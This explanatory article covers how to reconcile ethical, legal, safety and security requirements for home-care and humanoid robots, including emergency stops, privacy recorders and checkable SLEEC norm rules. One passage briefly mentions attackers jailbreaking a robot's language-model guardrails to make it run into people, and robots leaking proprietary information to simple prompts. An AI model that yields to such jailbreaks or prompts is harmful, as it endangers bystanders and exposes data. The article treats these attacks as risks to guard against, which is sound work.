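# Combining ethical, legal, safety and security requirements for robots in one specification

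## What the four kinds of requirement are and who writes them

A home-care robot helps an older or disabled person keep living at home. The research project ALMI built a prototype, a wheeled robot with an arm, for a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes its two jobs. It helps the user cook a simple pasta dish by bringing the ingredients and reminding her of the steps, and it calls emergency support if there is a fire or if it detects her lying on the floor. Such a robot needs a camera, a microphone, an arm and a network connection, and each of these gives somebody a reason to restrict what the robot may do.

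An ethical requirement for this robot is that in normal circumstances it must ask for the user's consent before calling in a human operator. A legal requirement is that the company behind it must follow the local privacy statute when it collects and stores sound and pictures from her home. A safety requirement is that the robot must stop within a stated distance when she steps into its path, and a security requirement is that strangers must not be able to look through the camera or move the arm over the network. Designers of humanoids and self-driving cars face the same four kinds of requirement. Different people write them, with very different degrees of precision, and mostly without checking them against one another.

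### How the four kinds differ

| Kind | Source of authority | What counts as breaking it | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Moral reasons, which governments, research funders, professional bodies and companies often set down as principles | The robot wrongs someone, for example by deceiving her or overriding her choice, even if she comes to no harm | No single body: users, ethicists, ethics committees, the public |
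| Legal | A statute, regulation or court ruling in force where the robot operates | The maker or operator does what the law forbids, or omits what it requires | Regulators and, in the end, courts |
| Safety | Engineering knowledge of how machines injure people, set down in standards and often backed by law | The robot's own operation, faults included, exposes people to more harm than the agreed limit | The manufacturer's engineers, test laboratories, safety inspectors |
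| Security | Engineering knowledge of how attackers work, again set down in standards and often backed by law | Someone without permission can control the robot, disable it or reach its data | Security testers, who try to break in |

The four kinds of requirement overlap. "Ethical" and "legal" describe where a requirement's force comes from, while "safety" and "security" describe what it guards against. Keeping strangers away from video of someone's bedroom is a security requirement that a statute usually imposes, and it would be an ethical requirement if no statute did. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) notes that the Australian Privacy Principles, which cover audio and video from homes, list security alongside duties on collection, consent and access. The label matters less than who may relax the requirement. The user can tell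 the robot to stop asking before it phones the operator, and an engineer with good test data can argue for a longer stopping distance, but nobody at the company can waive the statute.

Safety and security are easily confused, and some languages have a single word for both. Safety engineers start from hazards in the machine and its use, while security engineers start from a person with bad intentions. The most prominent hazards in robots are mechanical, though there may also be electrical and thermal ones, according to *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026). Much of the protection comes from "safety functions", chains that run from a sensor through processing logic to a switch or controller on the machine's output. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, likewise separate accidental from malicious harm. A humanoid that sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table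 has caused an accident, whereas an attacker could make a robot run into people on purpose by "jailbreaking" it, which means getting round the guardrails of the language model that steers it.

*From Framework to Reliable Practice* (2025) illustrates the limits of having one person judge all four kinds of requirement. People who had just met a social robot called ARI filled in a single questionnaire about its physical safety, data handling, protection against tampering and hacking, ethical behaviour and compliance with the law. A visitor can judge well whether the robot made her uneasy. For tampering, she is invited to look the robot over, including from behind, and say whether its makers have protected it. Her answer is evidence of how secure the robot looks, but a penetration tester might quickly reach a different conclusion about how secure it is.

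A robot can also meet one kind of requirement and violate another. Suppose a company designs its home-care robot to make a lonely user believe it is fond of her, so that she keeps her subscription, and the law requires only a printed notice that the product is a machine. If the company puts that notice in the box, it complies with the law but still violates the EPSRC principles of robotics, which rule out deceptive design that exploits vulnerable users. Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019) reprints these principles, which date from 2010 and are named after a British research funder.

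A robot can be safe but insecure. Braking trials don't include an attacker, so a robot may brake in time in every one and still obey anyone who finds its network address. Perlo and colleagues cite research in which commercial robots revealed proprietary information in response to simple prompts, an attack that requires no great skill.

Conduct can be ethical but unlawful. For example, a self-driving car waiting at a red light may be able to let an ambulance behind it through only by rolling over the stop line into an empty junction. Most people would want a driver to do this, but it is an offence under a traffic code that makes no exception.

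### From a requirement to a test

A requirement is a statement of what a system must do, must not do, or must be like. Engineers commonly divide requirements into functional ones, which describe the intended behaviour ("bring the pasta"), and non-functional ones, which give the criteria for judging how the system operates. *Systematic analysis of requirements for socially acceptable service robots* (2024) uses this division and groups its requirements under interaction, operability, perception, environment, privacy, regulations and safety. It has no separate headings for ethics or security, and such uneven coverage of the four kinds is fairly typical. The complete list of requirements is the specification, which people use to design the system and judge it.

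A requirement in a specification may be too vague to check. A testable criterion is a requirement stated with four parts: a quantity or event to observe, a procedure for observing it, a limit, and a rule for deciding pass or fail. In its *Assessment criteria*, the European telecommunications standards body ETSI insists that every requirement have a means of verification and a verdict of pass or fail.

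"Stop within a stated distance" is fairly easy to specify in all four parts. For wheeled indoor robots, *Robotics — Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* (2016), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines the quantity as the maximum distance that the origin of the robot's mobile platform travels between the start of the stop and the full stop. The procedure requires the robot to carry its rated load at its rated speed, on a hard, even floor with a coefficient of friction between 0.75 and 1.0, at 10 to 30 °C and no more than 80% humidity. Whoever writes the requirement has to set the limit, for example 40 centimetres. The rule for the verdict might be that the robot makes ten runs and fails if any one of them exceeds the limit.

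That last part matters because a robot that averages 35 centimetres but once slides to 45 passes a test on the average and fails a test on the worst run. In its test of rated speed, ISO takes the cautious option and counts the slowest of three consecutive successful runs.

Even this criterion is limited, because the same robot will slide further on a wet kitchen floor, which offers less grip than the test surface. ISO warns in the introduction that these performance criteria are not a verification of safety requirements. Somebody still has to argue that 40 centimetres on a dry test floor is short enough to protect a person with a walking frame at home.

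The instruction "respect the user's privacy" lacks all four parts. Microsoft gave almost exactly this instruction to developers of conversational software in 2018, in a list of ten guidelines that Robohub reprints. It does not specify a quantity to measure. An assessor could measure the number of images the robot stores, the hours of audio that leave the house, the number of people who can listen, or the user's own sense of intrusion, and a robot can do well on one of these and badly on another. Until someone chooses a quantity, there can be no procedure for measuring it. The instruction also sets no limit. Zero stored images would be a clear limit, but the robot needs its camera to notice that the user has fallen. Without a limit, no rule can separate a pass from a fail. The ARI questionnaire supplies a quantity, the share of visitors who feel that their privacy is at risk, and a procedure,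 the form itself. However, the quantity reflects only feelings, and visitors may feel comfortable with a robot that uploads everything.

A testable criterion in this area might be that no camera image leaves the robot while the user is in the bathroom. An assessor records all network traffic during twenty staged visits, and a single image fails the robot. This is a good criterion, but it is much narrower than the sentence it came from, because a robot could pass and still send the user's daughter a written description of what it saw. Calinescu and colleagues call such a stand-in a proxy, an actionable placeholder for the value behind an abstract principle. Their example is the user's assent as a proxy for her autonomy. An assessor can check the proxy, but whether it captures enough of the principle is a matter for argument that a perfect test score doesn't settle.

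### Who writes what

Legislatures write laws, which bind a company whether or not it agreed to them. In the European Union, at least the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) apply to a care robot, according to Calinescu and colleagues. The United Kingdom instead applies existing healthcare, consumer and data-protection law to such robots, with guidance from regulators such as the Information Commissioner's Office and the Care Quality Commission.

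Standards bodies write standards, which are voluntary in most countries. A company follows one because it wants to, because a customer insists, or because a law gives it a reason to. In the European Union, for example, a company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law that the standard supports. In China, the Standardization Administration of China oversees both mandatory national standards, which have the prefix GB, and recommended ones, which have the prefix GB/T.

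ISO is a federation of national standards bodies, and its committee TC 299 writes the robot standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical equipment, including the laser scanners that many robots use to detect people. The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national body, writes its own standards and republishes international ones. For example, BSI's *Robotics. Performance criteria and related test methods for service robots* (2016) is identical to the ISO document with the stopping test. The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) is the general standards body at the European level and has a cooperation agreement with ISO. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, works separately from these bodies and has gone further than the others in addressing ethics and measuring what a robot's software can do.

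Ethical principles have the most varied authors. UNESCO and the OECD have issued them for AI in general. Robohub's list of principles starts with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of 1950, and by 2019 it also included principles from research funders, trade unions, a committee of the House of Lords, the British health service, Google and IBM. Most of these authors could impose their principles only on themselves.

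Standards also differ in what they apply to. A product standard, such as ISO 13482 on the safety of personal care robots, sets properties that the finished robot must have. A process standard, such as IEEE 7000 on addressing ethical concerns during design, sets out how the robot's developers must work, including whom they consult, which risks they consider and what they write down. Assessors can certify against either. Conformity assessment, the demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements, can apply to a product, a process, a person or an organisation, according to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Guidance for drafting normative documents* (2026). The guidance's first principle is to keep different types of provision separate, so that a requirement is not mixed with the method of checking it.

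Certifying a company's process supports a different conclusion from certifying its product. A company could consult users, log every ethical concern and satisfy an auditor of its process, then ship a robot that films in the bathroom because the team weighed that concern and accepted it. Another company could consult no one and ship a robot that never films there. If a specification's safety requirements apply to the product and its ethical requirements apply to the process, meeting both shows that the robot stops in time and that its makers followed the required steps for considering ethical concerns, but not that the robot behaves ethically.

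This division of labour leaves gaps. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots in service, points out that ISO's robot standards cover physical behaviour, such as collision forces and emergency stops, but not whether a robot can recognise the limits of its authority or tell when it should decline to act. According to *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), ISO 13482 does not appear to address psychological and emotional safety. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) had already argued that standards for home-assistant robots, which might hand out medicine or have to raise the alarm when someone falls ill, must cover "ethical risk" as well as physical safety. Research projects have not filled these gaps either. *Robotics in Elderly Healthcare* (2023) reviewed 20 of them and called for much fuller treatment of ethical and legal questions.

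The rules that apply to a robot can depend as much on where it is used as on what it does. In Australia, using a robot in a residential care home may bring it under health, aged-care or medical-device rules, while suppliers often present robots for private homes as consumer or lifestyle products, even when they influence someone's care. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* calls this a grey zone. By contrast, Perlo and colleagues complain that the EU's AI Act and machinery rules overlap on robots and produce tangled requirements.

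### Three meanings of "combined"

A proposal to combine all these requirements might mean any of three things, and they differ enormously in difficulty.

Combining the requirements might mean putting them in one document. The EPSRC principles already do this, covering law, privacy, safety, security and deception in five short items. A single document is useful because it lets the engineer who sets the stopping distance see the privacy clause, but the requirements in it can still conflict.

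Combining the requirements might mean producing one consistent set of rules, so that in every situation that can arise in use, some available behaviour meets all of them. Suppose one rule is that the robot never call anyone against the user's wishes, and another is that it call for help whenever she has been on the floor for four minutes. If she falls, stays conscious and refuses a call, the robot will break one of the rules when the four minutes are up. The rule writers can resolve this conflict by adding an exception to one of the rules. SLEEC rules, which state a norm as a trigger, a response and a time limit, allow such exceptions. Once the rules are precise enough, software can do much of the logical work of finding such conflicts.

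One specification might also mean a single rule for choosing what the robot does when it cannot meet every requirement. Exceptions cover only the situations their writers foresaw, and sometimes the writers foresee a conflict but disagree about which requirement should give way. A rule for choosing ranks the requirements or assigns a penalty for falling short of each. It therefore determines how long the robot should delay calling an ambulance when a conscious person refuses one. A test laboratory cannot measure what that delay should be, so someone has to choose it and defend the choice to people who would have chosen differently.

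## How the requirements conflict

People who write requirements for robots use the word "conflict" for at least four kinds of situation, and a method that resolves one kind often doesn't help with another. In the strict sense, two requirements conflict if a situation could arise in the robot's use where no available behaviour meets both. Some disputes become conflicts in this sense only after someone has specified a number or a definition.

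### Four situations that people call conflict

Some pairs of rules cannot both be obeyed in any situation. Suppose an insurer requires a home-care robot to keep thirty days of camera images, and the company's privacy officer requires it to store none. These rules conflict whenever the camera is working, so adding an exception for particular situations would not help. Someone has to rewrite at least one of them, for example so that the robot keeps only the images from the seconds around a collision.

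Other rules clash only in some circumstances. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these boundary conditions from inconsistency in all circumstances. In one example, a robot helps patients get dressed, and a rule that protects privacy works well until a claustrophobic patient insists on keeping the curtains open. Such clashes are harder to find because both rules are sensible and a trial would go smoothly if no patient objected to closed curtains. The usual remedy is to add an exception, so that the robot closes the curtains before dressing a patient unless the patient asks it not to. A self-driving car that can avoid a collision only by crossing a solid line also needs an exception.

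Some requirements conflict because meeting one more fully means meeting another less fully. In *ARGOS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) prompted a language model to work out how hazards in a home might interact. In one of the resulting hypothetical scenarios, a child runs in front of a robot carrying hot soup, and the robot's emergency stop makes the soup spill and scald the child. Ignoring reaction time, a robot travelling at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 0.8 metres per second, it stops in 16 centimetres if it brakes hard, at 2 m/s², and in 64 centimetres if it brakes gently, at 0.5 m/s². If the safety requirement allows 40 centimetres and the soup stays in the bowl only under gentle braking, the robot cannot meet both requirements at that speed. If the safety requirement allows 70 centimetres, the robot can meet both by braking gently.

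Chen and colleagues' software resolved the case by rewriting the rule so that a robot carrying something hot limits its deceleration instead of stopping instantly. The robot then travels further before it stops, so somebody still has to check the stopping distance. Driving at 0.6 metres per second would shorten the gentle stop to 36 centimetres. Better design is often the easiest way to resolve a trade-off, and here a tight lid on the bowl would probably remove the problem.

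Finally, people may disagree about what a requirement means. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by an IEEE study group, lists three meanings of "stability". In engineering, a stable system settles to an equilibrium. Colloquially, a stable machine can act without harming anything around it. For people who build humanoids, stability means walking and balancing without falling over, or at least managing that risk as humans do. An engineer and an inspector could both accept the requirement "the robot must remain stable during a stop" and then disagree about whether a humanoid meets it by lowering itself to the floor when someone presses the stop button. They would have to agree on one meaning, because adding an exception or fitting a better motor would not settle the disagreement.

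### Safety against security

If a robot's arm traps its user against a wall, a paramedic needs to move the arm immediately, but a security requirement may make it obey only people who have logged in. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) passes on the advice to write a security requirement as the protection that the system must provide and to leave the mechanism open. If the requirement is "nobody can move the arm over the network without permission" rather than "the arm requires a password", the design can include a mechanical release that frees the joints by hand. Some of the conflict remains, because an abusive relative can pull the same release, and a burglar can press the stop button on a robot that was about to phone for help.

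Security updates can conflict with safety certification because assessors certify a particular version of a robot's safety software. If a company fixes a security flaw immediately, its robots will run a version the assessors haven't tested. If it waits for a new assessment, the robots stay open to attack in the meantime. Control Engineering's *How to create a physical AI security, safety framework* also warns that updates can introduce new risks and that attackers may intercept them. A common solution is to put the stopping function on a small separate controller, so that engineers can patch everything else without changing it. This works well as long as stopping the robot takes little more than opening a switch.

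The third clash arises when the robot's software detects a possible intruder. In an office network, administrators would disconnect the affected computer. *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) argues that isolating a computer that controls a machine may cause physical harm, because it also changes how people can observe and steer the machine. The paper calls for intermediate steps, such as read-only operation, limits on movement, isolation of selected parts, and a fallback state whose physical validity engineers have checked. A home-care robot carrying a saucepan might reject new commands from the network, keep avoiding obstacles, and set the pan down before it stops.

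The problem is worse for robots with legs. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, describes a four-legged robot that falls on a staircase because its motors shut down in response to a suspected attack. In an experiment the survey cites, unmitigated falls ended in impacts about three times as fast as those of controlled descents. Less than a second may pass between the detection of the attack and its physical consequence. An attacker who can't take over the robot but can set off its intrusion alarm could also use the shutdown to make it fall on people below.

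### The emergency stop of a robot that balances

On many machines, an emergency stop cuts the power immediately, which engineers call Stop Category 0. When someone presses the button on a wheeled home-care robot, the motors lose power, the brakes engage, and the robot stays where it is. It needs neither power nor working software to remain safe.

A two-legged humanoid stays upright only because its controller keeps correcting its balance. If it loses power while walking, it falls. Prather and Keller report that current humanoids average 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms. They write that locking the joints before cutting the power does not solve the problem, because engineers must assume that the locked pose is unstable. They also say that most safety standards contain the phrase "No new hazards shall be introduced during a stop". A walking humanoid therefore cannot meet both that requirement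 and a requirement to cut the power in an emergency. ISO has begun work on a standard for such robots, ISO 25785-1.

*Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorted 126 recorded events between people and humanoids into twelve types of accident. The most common was a fall onto a person, with 18 events, and another 6 were mishaps during a stop or restart. The counts suggest that the danger is real, but they don't measure how often a humanoid falls per hour of work.

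Conventional machine safety assumes that a machine without power is harmless, but a humanoid robot can fall when its power is cut. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Siemens, calls this the "fail-passive gap". The team put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a work cell of 3 by 1.5 metres and guarded the open side with a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anyone crossing it. When someone does, a certified safety controller sends the robot a stop message by radio, and the robot comes to a balanced standstill with its motors on. The paper's time budget shows how much of this stopping sequence can be certified.

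| Step | Time | Can existing methods evaluate it for certification? |
|---|---|---|
| Light curtain detects a person | 11 ms | Yes |
| Safety controller reads the signal | 4–10 ms | Yes |
| Safety controller runs its program | 15–40 ms | Yes |
| Stop message travels by radio | 30–39 ms | Yes |
| Robot receives the message | 5–20 ms | No |
| Robot reaches a balanced standstill | 0.3–1.0 s | No |

In a conventional machine, two monitored switches that cut the power replace the last two steps. In the Siemens reference design that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, these switches have a calculated rate of 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or roughly one in 700 million hours. Nobody has such a figure for the humanoid's balancing software. Ding and colleagues interrupted the radio link in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable stand within 1.3 seconds each time.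 This is encouraging, but twelve successes are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of one in five interruptions.

The slow final step also means that a light curtain has to be farther from the robot. The usual formula for this distance multiplies the total stopping time by a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, then adds an allowance for reaching through the beams. With the worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds, the curtain has to be almost 1.8 metres from the robot even before that allowance. Few kitchens have that much spare room, and the figure assumes that the robot is not walking towards the person.

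Stopping a walking robot faster can make it less safe. Ding and colleagues point out that too abrupt a halt can push the robot beyond what its balance controller can correct. If the stop message arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. The stopping time therefore depends on where the robot is in its stride, and an assessor has to use the longest one.

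Two research groups have tried to predict when a stop will work. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, define the stoppability of a state *x* as a probability:

*V*(*x*) = Pr(the robot reaches a stable standing posture within a time limit, without falling or another safety violation on the way | the stop begins in *x*)

A neural network estimates *V* after being trained on simulated stops from many states, each labelled by whether it succeeded. While the robot works, the network monitors its state and triggers a stop if *V* drops below a threshold α. Raising α causes more unnecessary stops, and lowering it causes more falls. No experiment can determine the right value of α, because it depends on how much risk to bystanders is acceptable.

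In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a task-independent stopping controller and two networks that predict whether a stop is still feasible. If either network predicts that it isn't, the robot stops trying to stand and switches its joints to damping mode, which makes its collapse less violent. In simulation, the controller stopped the robot successfully in 96.4% of 179,650 episodes that began from human movements not used in training. Failures were concentrated in difficult moments. In a separate set of 590 simulated trials, the robot failed in 9 of 510 stops during the easier movements, but in 45 of 50 during the hardest ones. A humanoid walking slowly through a care home would rarely be in such a state, which is a good reason to limit its speed.

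Both methods also make the update problem harder. *V* depends on both the robot and its particular stopping controller, so a patch that changes the controller also changes the states from which the robot can stop safely. The company then has to redo the simulations, and it can't avoid this by moving the stopping function to a separate switch.

When a fall is unavoidable, it matters where the robot lands. Prather and Keller sketch levels of emergency behaviour from 0, an immediate power cut, to 4, at which the robot always moves so that a sudden collapse would not endanger anyone nearby. At level 2 it curls up regardless of its surroundings, while at level 3 it checks its surroundings and plans a way to a safe state. Level 4 works even if the power fails without warning, but it restricts everything the robot does. For example, it would prevent a humanoid from leaning over someone to help them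 out of bed.

### Privacy and the data recorder

The home-care robot uses its camera to notice falls, but the bathroom, where the user is likely to slip, is also where a camera is least welcome. Processing the images on the robot itself helps, although Control Engineering notes that on-board computers may not be powerful enough for complex tasks. Replacing the camera with another sensor solves only part of the problem. Lidar, which measures distances with a laser, can detect a person's presence and movement, and Wi-Fi sensing can track people even through walls. Lidar data is less embarrassing than a photograph, but it still reveals when the user gets up at night and how long she spends in the bathroom. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on whether "privacy" is meant to cover her habits as well as her image.

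The requirement for transparency conflicts with the requirement for privacy. After an accident, investigators want to know what the robot sensed, what it did and why, so it seems reasonable to require a data recorder like the ones in aircraft. An experiment by Ding and colleagues gives an idea of how much data this takes: to measure how long a single stop lasted, they planned to align controller logs, network logs and high-speed video on a shared clock. In a home, the equivalent recording would show the user, her visitors and what they were doing.

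Such a recorder creates several conflicts. The user may ask the company to delete footage that an investigator has a right to see. The recording is valuable to a blackmailer, and details of the robot's internal workings could help someone planning an attack. Control Engineering also warns that sensitive data could be recovered from discarded robots and recommends a secure decommissioning step.

Engineers can reduce these conflicts considerably. The recorder can overwrite itself every few minutes and save a recording only after a collision or a hard stop, and encryption can make the file unreadable without the consent of two parties. But such a recorder would keep nothing useful if the robot failed to call for help while its user lay on the floor, because no collision or hard stop would trigger a save. Saving more would capture such failures but also more of the user's private life. Someone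 must also decide who holds the encryption keys, and the manufacturer is not an obvious choice because it may be at fault.

### How engineers look for conflicts between safety and security

IEC TR 63069, a technical report on industrial automation, gives principles for applying safety and security standards together. Under these principles, security measures should protect the safety functions, safety measures should not weaken security, and the two should be compatible. IEC TS 63074 covers security threats that could impair a machine's safety-related controls. Engineers still need a method for finding where a particular robot falls short of principles like these.

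In a joint analysis, engineers list the hazards and threats, then examine how the measures against them interact. *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) uses four categories for these interactions. Safety may depend on security, as when brakes are useful only if an attacker can't disable them. The two may reinforce each other, as when a hard limit on arm speed protects people from both software faults and hackers. They may also be antagonistic, as with the legged robot that shuts down on a staircase, or they may be independent.

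Antagonism is the category that common tools handle worst. Safety engineers draw fault trees, which show how combinations of failures lead to an accident, and security engineers draw attack trees, which do the same for an attacker's steps. Both connect events with "and" and "or". But with a humanoid, someone gets hurt if an attacker has control *and* the motors have power, or if the robot is in mid-stride *and* the motors do *not* have power. Power is dangerous in the first case and necessary in the second, which a tree without "not" can't represent. *Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021), a survey of such models, found that standard fault trees and attack trees can't express antagonism, and neither can two of the models that combine them.

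*Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) proposes a simpler check: searching for safety and security requirements that mention the same signals. If one requirement specifies when a door must unlock and another specifies when it must stay locked, the shared signal marks a possible conflict for a person to examine. The check takes little effort and is worth doing, but it would miss conflicts that arise through physics and not through software, such as when braking spills the soup, because the braking command and the soup's surface share no signal.

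*Safety Graph* (2026) maps how people respond to a fault during an attack, whereas earlier methods of mapping attacks stopped at the fault itself. In the paper's example, an operator at an industrial plant sees an alarm, follows the safety procedure and brings an engineering workstation online to inspect the control logic, which gives the attacker a new machine to break into. Something similar could happen when a technician connects a laptop to a robot after an unexplained stop.

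Part of the difficulty is organisational. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019) notes that safety and security specialists use different concepts and often work in different places. The systematic review *From antagonisms to synergies* (2025) describes the relations between the two fields as not yet well understood.

### Whether better hardware would remove the conflicts

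Most of these conflicts are arguably design failures. A lid solves the soup problem, and a mechanical release lets the paramedic in. The emergency-stop problem disappears if the company builds its care robot on wheels, as the ALMI project did. A company that chooses legs creates the problem itself, but it may have a good reason, since many homes have stairs.

For legged robots, the evidence is that better engineering reduces the conflict without removing it. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) tested a soft covering in real falls, including falls after a power loss. The covering reduced the area of the robot's surface under more than 10 megapascals of pressure from 674.8 to 142.6 square centimetres. *SafeFall* (2025) trained a humanoid to fall protectively and reduced the peak contact force by 68.3%. Both results mainly concern damage to the robot. A robot that shields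 its own head and hands as it falls may still land on someone, and neither figure measures how badly it would hurt that person.

The objection is much weaker where the requirements protect different interests. Better hardware can enforce any rule about who may open the data recorder, but people have to choose the rule. People also have to decide whether the robot should call for help when a fallen user refuses it, because a better sensor would only give the robot stronger evidence that she means it.

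## Writing norms as rules with exceptions that can be checked

Once a company has decided what its home-care robot should do when the user falls and refuses help, it must write the decision precisely enough for software to compare it with every other rule the robot must follow. Since 2022, researchers centred on the universities of York and Toronto have developed a method for this, named after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural (SLEEC) norms it covers. People with different kinds of expertise write the rules, software searches them for faults, and engineers then check a model of the robot against the rules.

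### From a principle to a rule

The method needs a list of what the robot can sense and do. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a robot that helps someone get dressed at home. The robot has cameras, voice recognition and a touch screen, it controls the lights and curtains, and the user wears a smart watch that detects falls. Calinescu and colleagues give two reasons for making such a list. Some capabilities raise ethical questions, such as how a camera affects privacy, and others are needed to meet a duty. For example, a robot that can tell when its user is unwell should also be able to call someone.

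Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers also choose the principles that apply. Townsend and colleagues start from seven duties proposed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, including fidelity, justice and the avoidance of harm. They add respect for autonomy, along with principles from law, professional codes and standards such as BS 8611. They leave the principles unranked because they think the importance of each depends on the context.

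Next, the group chooses a proxy for each principle and links it to a capability. For example, assent is a proxy for autonomy and depends on voice recognition. One principle often has several proxies. For the dressing robot, the user's instructions were a second proxy for autonomy, and privacy had one proxy for keeping her body out of view and another for protecting her data. Proxies for the same principle can conflict. A user might instruct the robot to phone her daughter after any fall, then fall a month later and tell it not to call. Both the instruction and the refusal express her autonomy, so the rule writers have to decide which one the robot should follow.

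The group then drafts a simple rule and looks for cases where following it would cause problems. Townsend and colleagues begin with "when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them", which respects her autonomy. But if she is undressed, people outside may see her, so the group adds an exception for that case, in which the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. Refusing could upset her badly, so a further exception has the robot open them if she is highly distressed. An "unless" clause like these, which cancels or replaces a rule's response, is called a defeater.

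The robot must be able to detect whatever triggers each defeater, and this can add new requirements. For example, an exception for distress, added out of compassion, requires software that infers emotions, and Townsend and colleagues note that using such software may create a legal duty to tell the user about it. The group therefore re-examines each revised rule until nobody raises another concern. If the members cannot agree, or the robot cannot have a capability that the rules require, Calinescu and colleagues recommend cancelling the project, which they regard as a good outcome.

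### The rule language

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, define a language for these rules. One of the rules for the ALMI home-care robot looks like this:

`when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater`

Capitalized names refer to events, which happen at a particular moment, and lowercase names refer to measures, which the robot can read whenever it needs them. An optional "otherwise" gives a fallback for a missed deadline. For example, a firefighting drone that starts filming near a person must sound its alarm within two seconds; otherwise, it must fly home.

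Users of the language must replace vague phrases such as "in a few minutes" with a number and give every ban a time limit, so that no rule can permanently disable a capability. The lawyers, ethicists and psychologists who tried it had to reword some of their rules but found it intuitive overall. The language supplies at least two parts of a testable criterion, the event to observe and the limit.

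Precise rules can still be wrong. If several exceptions apply, the last one prevails, and if it has no response, the whole rule requires nothing. In one of Getir Yaman and colleagues' rules, the dressing robot must call support when the user has fallen, unless she does not assent, unless there is an emergency. They explain that the robot needs her assent except in an emergency. But under the language's definition, an emergency makes the last exception apply, and because no response follows it, a robot that ignored her would comply. Adding "then SupportCalled" at the end would correct this. A search for conflicts would not reveal the mistake, because a rule that requires nothing cannot conflict with another rule.

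### Two ways of checking a set of rules

Getir Yaman and colleagues' software translates each rule into tock-CSP, a notation for processes that interact through events. An event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. Each rule becomes a process that permits some sequences of events, known as traces, and excludes the rest. To compare two rules, the software runs their processes side by side, so that an event they share can happen only when both permit it. A program called a model checker then explores every state the combined processes can reach, looking for any from which they cannot continue.

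In one example, the drone must fly home within a minute of its battery becoming critical. Another rule forbids it to fly home for five minutes after its alarm sounds. The model checker finds a dead end if the alarm sounds 13 seconds after the battery becomes critical, because 47 seconds later the drone must fly home but is still forbidden to.

The software also reports states in which time can pass but nothing else can happen, which may be too strict. For example, one rule might require the drone to fly home and another might require it to sound its alarm, with no deadline for either. The drone could do one and then the other, but the translation blocks each response while the other is pending, so the software reports a conflict.

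This method compares rules two at a time and skips pairs that have no events in common. For a set of 21 rules, that left 49 of the 210 possible pairs. Because it only checks pairs, it can miss faults that involve three rules. LEGOS-SLEEC, which Feng and colleagues built, examines the whole set instead. It translates the rules into first-order logic and uses a satisfiability checker to determine whether any trace could make all of them true. Users can also enter purposes, which the robot must remain able to achieve, and concerns, which are behaviours that the rules ought to prevent.

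| Fault | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | A situation can arise in which every continuation breaks a rule | A call that one rule requires by minute 3 and another forbids until minute 4 |
| Redundancy | Removing a rule leaves the permitted traces unchanged | A rule to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, when two other rules already ensure that they open within 20 |
| Over-restrictiveness | No permitted trace achieves a stated purpose | The robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of calling, so it cannot stay for half an hour |
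| Insufficiency | Some permitted trace contains a stated concern | The rules let a patient disconnect the sensors that monitor her health |

Let *L*(*R*) be the set of traces that obey the rules *R*. The rules are over-restrictive for a purpose *p* when none of these traces achieves *p* (*L*(*R*) ∩ *L*(*p*) = ∅), and insufficient against a concern *c* when at least one of them exhibits *c* (*L*(*R*) ∩ *L*(*c*) ≠ ∅). Adding a rule can remove traces from *L*(*R*) but never add any, so it may rule out a concern but may also remove the last trace that achieved some purpose.

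When LEGOS-SLEEC finds a fault, it highlights the clauses responsible and, for conflicts and insufficiencies, shows an example trace. It finds a conflict when other rules forbid a response for the entire time allowed for it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some conflicts take other forms, so a result with no faults is weaker evidence than a reported fault.

### The fall and the smoke alarm

Calinescu and colleagues illustrate both methods with two rules for the ALMI robot, R2 and R3. They repair R3 after finding two faults.

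| Rule | Trigger | Response | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
| R3 | The user is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If she does not assent, do not call for 4 minutes |
| R3, repaired | The user is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If she is responsive and does not assent, do not call for 1 minute |

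Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at minute 1. R2 requires a call by minute 3, but R3 forbids one until minute 4. The rules conflict in this way whenever the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall. A reader could easily miss the conflict because it depends on the order and timing of two rare events.

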